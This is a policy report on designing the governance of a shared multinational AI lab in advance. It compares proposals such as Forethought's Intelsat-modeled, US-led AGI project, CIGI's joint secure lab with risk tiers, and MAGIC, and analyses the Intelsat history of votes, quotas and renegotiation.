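# Designing and Testing the Governance of a Multinational AI Research Lab in Advance

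## What a shared international AI lab is, and what preparing its governance means

A shared international AI lab, or shared lab, is an AI research laboratory that the governments of several countries fund and oversee. Private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build today's most capable AI models, and no group of governments has yet built one together. The nearest thing to a shared lab is the European Future AI Lab. Seven countries launched this public-private venture in Paris in December 2026, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported. It should start operations in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

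Most proposals start from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 because no country could pay for the machines alone. A shared lab would have a charter, the treaty or founding document that sets its purpose, members, governing bodies and powers. A council of representatives from the member countries would make the main decisions. At CERN, according to Chatham House, each member state sends two delegates to the council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Each state has one vote, and decisions are made by simple majority.

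Under the most ambitious plans, the lab would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, requires that several governments both sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee such a project. Under the second condition, a company that takes grants from five governments is not a shared lab unless those governments can also redirect or stop it.

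### Labs, regulators, inspectors and networks

Calls for "an international institution for AI" often conflate bodies that would do different work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts that work into eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: doing safety research, building expert agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

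They assembled four model institutions from these functions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check that countries follow them, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one precedent. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, would pool researchers and computers for work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse.

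The Collaborative and the Safety Project could both be shared labs, but Ho and colleagues had doubts about each. A Collaborative has to spread the benefits of powerful models without letting the models leak. A Safety Project needs access to models that companies own and have good reasons to guard, and it may draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the dangerous work.

A regulator tells others what they may build, and doesn't need to own any AI chips to do so. An inspection agency checks whether countries or companies have kept their promises. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would create bodies like these. Its executive council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that maintains limits on AI research and development, and either country could veto that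 body's decisions. A network of national institutes is looser still. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada each set up an AI safety institute with its own staff, and the institutes then began signing cooperation agreements in pairs.

Governments have recently shown more interest in testing and oversight than in a shared lab. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A regulator and a shared lab can coexist, but the lab's charter needs terms that the regulator's does not. A regulator fails when nobody obeys it, whereas a shared lab can fail by building something dangerous. The lab also owns something that its members may want to take for themselves.

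### How a frontier model is made, and where the owners must decide

Making a frontier model requires computers, data and people, and computers are the hardest to share out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Governments that want a shared lab must therefore decide whether to rent computers abroad or build their own, and on whose territory. The paper would allow renting at the start but warns that a foreign supplier could cut the lab off.

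In the training run that follows, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of computers will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. The figures for runs exclude salaries, and a top company may undertake several such projects in a year. The owners have to approve the size of the run and decide who may stop it halfway if the model shows unexpected abilities.

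The training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stored as a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and if a thief copies the file, nothing is visibly missing. So the owners need to decide where to keep the file and who can unlock it.

Developers next train the model further to shape its behaviour, often following a written statement of how it should act. Deciding how the model should act is a product decision for a company, but for a lab owned by ten countries it is also a constitutional decision, because the statement could make the model favour one government over the others. The model is then tested to find out whether it helps people make weapons or break into computers, and whether it does what its operators intend. Someone has to decide beforehand which results would block a release and who judges borderline cases.

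Abecassis and colleagues mention that the lab could release its model by licensing it, running it centrally with access for members, or publishing it openly, and they leave the choice to the founding members. Open publication differs from the other two because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Some of these decisions must be made much faster than others. A council that meets twice a year can choose a site, but it can't respond in time when a training run goes wrong. Much of the design problem is therefore deciding which decisions belong to the council and which to the people who run the lab. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases its whole plan on the idea that most countries need a say in only a few of them.

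### What a charter must settle

Few published plans cover everything a charter would have to. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) concentrates on security and draws on the operating rules of laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, gives more detail on how research directors and member governments would divide authority. The table lists the matters a charter would have to cover, with answers that have been proposed or are already in use.

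| Matter | What the charter has to answer | An existing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | May the lab train the most powerful models, or only study how to make models safe? | Ho and colleagues describe a lab of each kind |
| Members | Who signs first, who may join later, and whom can the council refuse or suspend? | CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 |
| Money | Do members pay in cash alone, or also in computers, data and staff? | Abecassis and colleagues would accept both, in calibrated amounts |
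| Votes | Does each country have one vote, or do votes follow investment? Which decisions need a supermajority? | CERN gives one vote per country; Forethought would weight votes by investment |
| Director's powers | What may the director do without asking the council? | CFG would give programme directors wide freedom, under a board of member representatives |
| Security | Who may see the code, and where do the weights sit? | Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw on high-containment biology labs |
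| Ownership of results | Do models, patents and trade secrets belong to the lab, its members or its contractors? | Forethought would have the lab own them |
| Sharing of benefits | Does every member get the same access, and do outsiders get any? | Abecassis and colleagues suggest equal licences, or licences scaled to contributions |
| Emergency powers | Who can halt a run or switch off a model at once, and when must the council confirm it? | Cass-Beggs and colleagues examine contingency measures for global security threats |
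| Exit | What may a departing member take: its money, a copy of the model, the machines on its soil? | Forethought would split encrypted weights among founding members, so that no country could leave with a working model |
| Amendment | How many votes change the charter, and does it expire? | Forethought asks for two-thirds of votes and treats its text as interim |

Drafters cannot fill in these rows independently. For example, if votes are allocated by investment, the funding clause also determines who wins most votes. If half the machines are in one country, the exit clause has different consequences for that country than for the other members.

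### The argument for acting early

Governments that refuse to share an AI lab today might change their minds after an accident or a sudden leap in what AI can do. This political opening may be short, and writing a charter from scratch is slow. Negotiators in a hurry will therefore use whatever text already exists, and whoever wrote it will have shaped the lab. Forethought is more confident in this argument for preparing now than in the case for the lab itself. It tentatively supports an international AGI project, but thinks the best version is worth working out in case sentiment shifts.

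Drafting then looks like a small effort that could prevent larger problems later. This argument is weaker for anyone who thinks a shared lab would do harm, because having a finished text also makes the lab more likely.

Setting up an international organisation can take years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began negotiating its permanent agreements in 1969, and they took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use for AI training costs, 2.4 times a year, the price of a leading training run rises about 33-fold in four years. A budget that covered a leading run when such talks began would therefore cover about 3% of one when they ended, so a charter written in advance needs a funding formula rather than a fixed sum. But Intelsat was already running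 satellites under interim agreements during the negotiations, which suggests that a short provisional text can be enough to begin with.

The claim that openings are short has less support. CFG's *CERN for AI* urged the new European Commission, which took office in December 2024, to move fast because the next few months could "make or break" the project. Seven countries launched a lab two years later, so either the opening lasted longer than CFG feared or it returned in a smaller form. Abecassis and colleagues also describe a closing window, but they mean that costs and foreign dependence are rising, which is a reason to build soon rather than to keep a draft ready.

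A rushed conference would plausibly favour whoever brings a draft text, but it could also adopt the draft's errors. Forethought, for example, says the specifics of its own proposal are almost certainly wrong.

Scientists made an early and prominent call to prepare in 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, held its third session in Venice. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell were among those present. Gardels printed the group's recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In the first, headed "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", the scientists asked states to agree on technical and institutional measures for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale". They proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt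 minimum precautions: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires (warning levels that trigger action). They also wanted contingency plans and, eventually, safety and verification funds equal to a third of AI research and development spending.

The Venice statement calls for a standing body to coordinate regulators and for funds to pay for independent research, but not for a shared lab. Both supporters of a lab and people who would rather prepare inspections can use its reasoning about timing.

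### Four degrees of preparation

"Preparing" can mean anything from writing a memo to hiring staff. The simplest form is a paper design, which a few people can write in months and which binds nobody. Nearly everything published so far is a paper design. Forethought's draft treaty is one too, because no government has negotiated any of it.

An agreed draft text is a charter whose wording officials from several countries have settled, even if their governments have not signed it. Producing one takes far more effort than writing a think tank's draft, and it exposes disagreements that a think tank can leave out. Officials can also use the agreed text in exercises to practice making decisions under it.

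A standing preparatory body, often called a preparatory commission, sets up an organisation before its treaty takes effect. It can hire a small staff, draft financial and security rules, and compare possible sites. Governments created a provisional council for CERN in 1952, two years before the laboratory formally existed. A body like this keeps the plan current as the technology changes, as long as it continues to be funded.

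The fullest way to prepare is to run a working lab, small at first, whose members make decisions about real money. This tests a charter in ways that a document cannot. But once the lab is running, its employees and host country have interests to defend and it is bound by contracts, so a bad rule is harder to change.

### Where the proposals part

Four positions differ on who must belong to a lab and how far preparation should go. Forethought would work out the rules of a US-led project now, using Intelsat as a model, so that they are ready if the US government's attitude changes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would design a secure lab for joint work on advanced AI, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals back one together. Abecassis and colleagues and CFG would pool the resources of European and other mid-sized countries in a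 working lab soon, without waiting for either superpower. Others would put the effort into regulation, inspection and limits on what anyone may build, instead of preparing a shared lab.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. If governments seldom use institutions designed in advance, there is much less reason to draft a charter and more reason to open a small lab. The US-led plan needs a voting rule that lets the lab act quickly without letting the United States make every decision, and a way to hold the host country to the agreement once the machines on its soil contain something valuable. If rehearsals teach officials little, they can learn whether a charter works only by running a real lab, when mistakes already cost money.

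## The case for drafting a US-led shared project now

Forethought assumes that no shared lab will matter much unless the United States joins it. It therefore proposes a design that the US might accept, in which the US would run the lab from day to day and its allies would have a say in a few important decisions. The design is meant to be ready in case leaders suddenly ask for one.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if a private company builds AGI first, its government will probably step in. The result would still be a government project, but officials would have set it up in a hurry and without other countries. Forethought has also proposed that once AI passes certain thresholds, the US should pause frontier development for one month and bring other countries together to draft treaties.

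### What the project is meant to achieve

The author compares a shared project with three alternatives. A US-only government project would be less bureaucratic and easier to keep secret, but a shared one would limit the power of any single country and so make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. A shared project might also have a longer lead over its competitors, because it would pool several countries' resources, and a long lead would give it time to pause. Private companies under regulation would spread power more widely and probably innovate faster, but they would also race one another. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the author thinks it is less feasible, and a deadlock in the Security Council could stall it.

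The author thinks most of the benefit comes from two features. The project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, and it should prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

*AGI and World Government* explains why the monopoly needs a check. Whoever builds AGI first has to choose the rules it follows, and the project's board would normally make the final decision. If AI systems then took over AI research and improved very quickly (an intelligence explosion), the project could soon own superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, while nobody else had anything close. Its board would then be deciding what happens to the rest of the world, even if no one had meant to found a world government.

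This reasoning fails if bottlenecks slow progress or if competitors catch up soon, and Forethought holds its policy conclusions only weakly. Those conclusions still explain some clauses that would look odd in the charter of a physics laboratory. Voting shares stay fixed because a country that could create digital citizens at will might otherwise gain votes by outgrowing its partners. The terms are temporary because people should be able to design a better permanent arrangement with AGI's help. Countries outside the project receive guarantees because a country that expects permanent subjection has reason to steal the model or bomb the data centres.

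### The January 2026 proposal

Nine countries would found the organisation, provisionally called "Intelsat for AGI". The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they have arrangements for handling one another's secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips.

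Taiwan is also essential to that chain, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could join as an ordinary member, but the author presumes the US would not accept it as a founder. The author admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

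Money and votes both follow equity, the share of the project that each investor owns.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers | 23%, on sale in stages | Countries only; companies and individuals get profits but no votes |

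The eight allies would own an average of just under 2% each. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and the text implies that countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10%. If so, the US would supply about 78% of the money until later buyers arrived (52 parts out of 67), and about 58% once they had bought all the equity on offer. The allies' money would therefore help only modestly at the start, when the project would need it most.

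A board of governors would run the organisation, with a seat for every country that had made more than 1% of the investment. A simple majority of votes would settle most matters, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. The draft treaty puts nine matters in this class:

- which company gets the contract to build the AI
- limits on the written statement of how the AI should behave, for example a rule that it may not be loyal to one country or person
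- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a country or company that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement
- amendments to the treaty

In the summary of the proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition, probably by mistake. The omission matters because an ally with 2% of the equity has far more influence when votes are counted by country than by share. A negotiator who worked from the treaty text alone would give the allies less protection than the author intended.

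Members would also give up the freedom to train frontier models independently. The treaty text sets out something close to a licence, although the summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 operations (the individual calculations in a training run) if the organisation approves and can verify that the model is not learning to automate AI research. The organisation may move the threshold as training methods improve. The exception draws on an argument made elsewhere in Forethought's series that a shared project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting. Nobody yet knows whether developers can separate these abilities so neatly, and the argument's author is also unsure.

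The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner. The author accepts this because a project far ahead of everyone else can pause and resume development when it chooses. The author also expects AI systems to do most of the safety research eventually, so extra months are more valuable once those systems exist.

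The author expects the largest of those runs to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project. Abecassis and colleagues' much lower projections imply about $38 billion for the leading run in 2030. The gap may come partly from what each figure includes, such as the price of the computers. It matters politically because the other eight founders' 15% would come to $150 billion on the first estimate and less than $6 billion on the second.

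Half the computers would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Kill switches and divided encryption keys are meant to stop the US from taking the whole project for itself.

Countries that stay outside could still benefit if they did not train models above the threshold without permission or launch cyberattacks on members. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

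The whole treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide.

### How Intelsat got its terms

The structure comes from Intelsat, whose history provides most of the proposal's factual support. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the US could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson's reply recommended a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May. According to Forethought, the government also wanted to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which was planning its own satellite network. That network would mainly have connected rich countries, but US officials wanted to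 reach developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

In August 1962, Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which created Comsat, a company with private shareholders, and directed it to raise money and find foreign partners, as Katkin recounts in *Communication Breakdown* (2005). The US had made this commitment without consulting other countries, and it had no serious plan for how a shared system would work. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, one participant recalled counting about fourteen agencies trying to define the administration's policy.

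By February 1964, American officials preparing to meet the Europeans in Rome described their thinking on permanent arrangements as "still not very far advanced" in the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964). They thought US bargaining power might be at its peak in the first years, while the US had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. They believed the Europeans knew this too, and would probably demand assurances about the later structure in return for letting Comsat manage the early one.

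The two sides struck roughly that bargain. On 20 August 1964, governments signed interim agreements that favoured the US and provided for a renegotiation. The agreements took effect the same day because only two governments had to sign without reservation.

The terms appear in full in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators set the quotas from estimates of telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls, which helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the annex lists 61.0%, and the nineteen quotas total 100% only with that figure.

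Newcomers together could take at most 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The US would therefore keep at least 83% of its original 61.0% share, which is 50.6% of the votes. Forethought puts this minimum at 50.5%. A starting share of 60.1% would have let the US fall to 49.9%, below a majority, so 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped.

The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it could not agree, a majority of votes decided ordinary business, which gave the decision to the US. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 more.

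Suppose the US wanted a budget that the Europeans disliked. It needed 12.5 votes besides its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the US still had to find 4 in Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied alone. If the committee remained deadlocked for sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 on the main decisions needed to get the first satellites working. The three non-European allies, which the US had insisted on bringing into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, were then enough. Britain had 8.4 votes, so its support alone would still not have been enough.

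Europe could therefore delay the US on these matters but not stop it permanently. The US always needed some allied support, and it could not hold a valid meeting unless other members with at least 8.5 votes between them attended.

The agreement also based members' contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million and required them to hold a special conference before the total could exceed $300 million. A fixed limit like this would suit an AI lab less well, because its costs would grow much faster.

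Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, later than the target of late 1967 but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### The promised renegotiation

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend permanent terms by January 1969 and the US to call a conference within three months of that report. The permanent terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecommunications. They also had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

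The US called the conference on time, in February 1969, but the talks took more than two years. A preparatory committee spent the rest of 1969 narrowing down the competing proposals. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, a working group turned it into a draft, and delegates agreed on the text in May 1971. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. The 1964 agreement had no expiry date, so its interim terms stayed in force until the replacement was ready. The US, which liked those terms more than any other member did, therefore lost nothing from the delay.

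Even so, the US did give up its dominance. The permanent terms capped its vote at 40% regardless of how much it used the system, and management passed from Comsat to Intelsat itself in a transition that ended in 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) made the principal organ an assembly in which each country had one vote and substantive decisions required two-thirds of those voting.

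Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional systems began to compete with it in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. Katkin counts more than 200 commercial communications satellites in orbit by 2000, only 19 of them Intelsat's. That year the US Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise. It became a private company in 2001, and investors bought its satellites for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure the new owners kept serving poor countries, but it had no satellites and could rely only on legal and political pressure.

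### What the comparison supports

Intelsat is good evidence that the US will sometimes share a technology it could have kept. Comsat, the US company behind the project, had ordered the first satellite before any partner signed, and its share offering raised $200 million, enough to cover the expected cost of the whole system. The US government still chose to bring in partners, because a system imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda.

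This precedent is weaker evidence for drafting a charter years ahead. The US went from a domestic law to a signed international agreement in two years with almost no advance design. It managed this because it was in a hurry, negotiated with a small group and put off the hardest questions. A determined government might do the same for AI without a charter drafted in advance.

But American officials did draft an interim agreement for the Rome meeting, which they then took to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome, according to *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The final terms favoured the US, as one would expect when the strongest party also writes the first draft. For Forethought's purposes, this may mean that other countries need a draft more than the US does.

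AGI also differs from satellite communications in how much is at stake. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do almost every kind of paid mental work. Forethought argues that larger gains make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth having. But they also make it more tempting for the strongest member to keep everything. An ally shut out of AGI might lose its independence, which is a far greater harm than the poor deal on telephone service that an ally could get from Intelsat.

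Military use was a problem even for satellites. In March 1964 the Pentagon was considering a joint system with Comsat, and Chayes reported that Sweden and Austria had refused to join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The armed forces eventually built separate satellites, and the 1971 agreement barred military use of Intelsat's specialised services. A shared lab could not separate military and civilian uses as easily, because the same model weights can be used to plan a cyberattack or write a contract. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted founders, and hopes that AI might one day monitor how members use the models.

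Private companies also control more of AI than they did of early satellite technology. The US government developed much of that technology, controlled every American rocket, and from 1965 barred launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. It overrode AT&T, the private leader, before the company had built its satellite network. Private companies already own nearly all the advanced AI chips and employ the people who know how to use them, so the government would have to buy, persuade or compel these companies. Forethought tries to make the plan attractive to them with development contracts, equity and very large budgets.

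The allies have more bargaining power now than they did in the 1964 Intelsat negotiations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system then, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Today the US depends on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make advanced chips and on TSMC in Taiwan for the chips themselves. This should get the allies better terms, but it could also slow the talks. Intelsat's negotiations went quickly partly because Europe had little to bargain with. The allies' leverage may not last if the US builds its own chip industry or buys all the chips it needs first. The leverage from TSMC also belongs to Taiwan, which the proposal leaves out of the founding group.

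The comparison is weakest on renegotiation. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. An intelligence explosion could instead leave the US much further ahead when the permanent talks began. Forethought acknowledges that this would make the US less willing to trade away later influence. Yet its draft sets the deadline up to five years after AGI arrives, when the US lead might be largest, and has no fallback if the deadline passes. The delay would let people use much better AI to design the permanent terms, but the allies would have to bargain after losing most of their leverage. The promise of renegotiation is therefore worth much less to them than it was to the Europeans in 1964.

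### Why the US and its allies might sign

The author gives the US several reasons to share. Allies would pay part of the cost. Foreign researchers might refuse to help build AGI that the US alone controlled, and some Americans might prefer an international project to a national one, particularly under a president whom AI researchers disliked. The strongest reason is probably that members could promise the project first access to the best chips, help ASML and TSMC expand, and agree not to supply countries that broke the rules.

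The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. Another threat would be to start their own programme, as France, Germany, Spain and Britain did with Airbus when they didn't want an American monopoly in jet airliners. The author even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

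The author says none of this is likely now. It becomes more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that whoever gets it first may be able to disempower everyone else. The author adds that the threats need not be very credible, since the US would give up so little by joining. But the allies gain less by signing if the US gives up less.

The author describes two situations in which American leaders might consider the plan. In the first, they see AI as comparable in importance to electricity or the internet, and the plan appeals to them mainly because it shares the cost. In the second, they take an intelligence explosion seriously and would accept much larger sacrifices. The author thinks the first situation is more likely, but that a shared project is more likely to happen in the second. Drafting the plan is therefore preparation for a situation the author considers less likely,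 but it can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources.

If the allies don't join and the US builds AGI by itself, they will have no control over it and no claim on what it earns. Almost any seat on the board would be better for them, provided the US keeps its promises after AGI exists.

In the author's preferred sequence, a small group of other democracies has formed a coalition that can bargain as one by the time advocacy inside the US prompts Washington to open talks. Intelsat's history supports this part of the plan. Comsat wanted to deal with each European country separately, but the Europeans wrote in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and the US gave way. The allies could also prepare a coalition today, whatever Washington's current position. They would need to agree on which decisions they most want to influence and what they would withhold if the US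 refused.

### The author's doubts

The author assumes that some of the specifics are wrong, and also worries that the arrangement would be unlike anything governments have tried, that a committee of countries might make worse decisions than companies do, and that a monopoly on AGI concentrates power even if nine governments share it. The author concedes that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches.

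In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, the author also reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, for two reasons. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone now seems more likely to be muted, and ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what its makers intend. If both are true, there is less need for a monopoly that can pause development. There is also less need for a ready-made treaty, because governments would have more time to write one after they saw the problem.

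Forethought does not plan to take most of this research further. That weakens the case for drafting early, because the plan depends on having a text that is usable on short notice, and this one will become outdated. The training threshold reflects the methods of early 2026, and the choice of founders reflects who makes essential chip equipment now. The decision to contract out development assumes that the leading companies will still need the project's money. A government that wanted to use the draft in 2030 would have to check all of these assumptions with little time to do so.

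## The case for preparing a secure safety lab that rival powers share

Forethought's plan would leave China out of the founding group and perhaps out of the project. Other authors think the lab most worth preparing is one that rivals share, where researchers from both sides do the most dangerous work under strict containment. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic, would harm every country no matter who had trained it. A lab that excludes China, the second-largest AI power, can't prevent this, and it gives China a reason to hurry.

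The idea of putting a dangerous technology under a single international owner goes back at least to the American proposals for atomic energy in 1946. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has developed the idea for AI in two papers. In the 2025 paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues assume that governments have become willing to cooperate ambitiously, and compare a joint lab with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". The national project already has official support in Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged one in 2024, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts.

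### The lab's place in CIGI's draft treaty

CIGI's earlier paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), describes what the lab would do and which other bodies would exist alongside it. It proposes a treaty like those governments use for climate change, in which countries first agree on aims and principles, then negotiate the harder commitments one at a time in separate protocols. The most urgent protocol would cover public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers.

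| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Who may build the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, under their own country's rules |
| Two | Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common international standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the joint lab |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better controls reduce the risk |

Suppose a company wants to train a model that might be able to design new viruses. A scientific commission would estimate the risk, using tests of similar models and rough indicators such as the amount of computing. A political council would already have decided how much risk belongs in each tier. If the model fell in tier three, neither the agency that sets standards and monitors compliance nor the national bodies it accredits would give the company a licence. The shared lab could build the model instead, but only if the agency recommended it,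 the council authorised it and the benefits to the world justified the risk. A separate adjudicator would settle disputes between countries.

When scientists disagree about a risk, the council and agency would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The paper mentions that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the council set the same limit for licensed AI, and estimates for a new model ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the council would use the 1 in 1,000 estimate and the company could not build the model. Estimates for AI will probably vary at least this much for some time, so the rule would push many systems into the upper tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect the rule to motivate developers to improve the science of risk estimation. The rule would also make seats on the commission so valuable that rivals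 would fight over them.

The lab's workload is hard to plan for. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, few or no models would need to be in tier three, and the lab would mostly do safety research for its members. If AI advances quickly and nobody can control it reliably, many of the most advanced systems would belong in the lab, though even the lab would refuse to train the most powerful ones. Governments would be funding the lab without knowing whether it would be a research institute or the only place in the world allowed to build frontier AI.

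The lab might also discover threats before anyone else does, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues include contingency measures for identifying and responding to them. Rivalry makes responding harder. If an experimental model found a flaw in the software that runs power grids, the American and Chinese staff would learn of a flaw that could be used as a weapon as well as repaired. Under the 2024 framework, the council considers the lab's recommendations, but it has no voting rule or deadline. One member could exploit the flaw while the council deliberated. A charter could reduce this danger by requiring the lab to tell the software's maker immediately, without waiting for the council.

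CIGI, like Forethought, wants the rules ready before a crisis. Its 2024 paper adds that countries are more likely to promise to share the gains from AI, and to keep that promise, if they make it before the gains exist. This is a good reason for rivals to negotiate now, although the US lead in computing already gives both sides some idea of who would be giving more away.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Political tension could make AI development more secretive and more tolerant of risk. Much of the technology for detecting how others use their computers isn't ready. There is no agreed way to measure whether a system is safe enough, and countries need an incentive to join institutions that would restrict them. They recommend testing the proposed measures against difficult scenarios before governments adopt them.

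### MAGIC, an earlier and stricter version

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) had already proposed a lab that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. CIGI, by contrast, would let licensed companies build moderately risky systems. MAGIC's ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that read medical images.

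Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above 10^24 operations. They would then track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Forethought's threshold of 10^27 is a thousand times higher. Part of the difference probably comes from the growth of training runs between 2023 and 2026, but the thresholds also have different purposes. Forethought mainly wants to stop others from automating AI research, whereas MAGIC would stop anyone from scaling up systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

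The lab's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, rather than trying to build the most powerful model first. They would look for new designs that matched these models and were provably safe, and would train anything stronger only after finding them. If the proofs failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific results, for example from successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which the lab could give to every member at almost no extra cost.

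Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for safer designs of this kind. Companies have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with the methods MAGIC was supposed to replace, so a lab that followed this plan today would start much further behind.

For security, the lab would keep its sensitive computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and bar them from similar work after they left. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. The proposal suggests a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. Singapore has since organised two international exchanges on safety research. The second, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

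This level of security conflicts with the promise that every country can take part. The proposed compromise is for many countries to join the moratorium and share the benefits while a small, carefully chosen group does the research. That might satisfy a country with no AI industry, but a great power would be unlikely to give up its own programme and rely on reports from a lab its scientists couldn't enter. The US and China would therefore both need people inside the lab.

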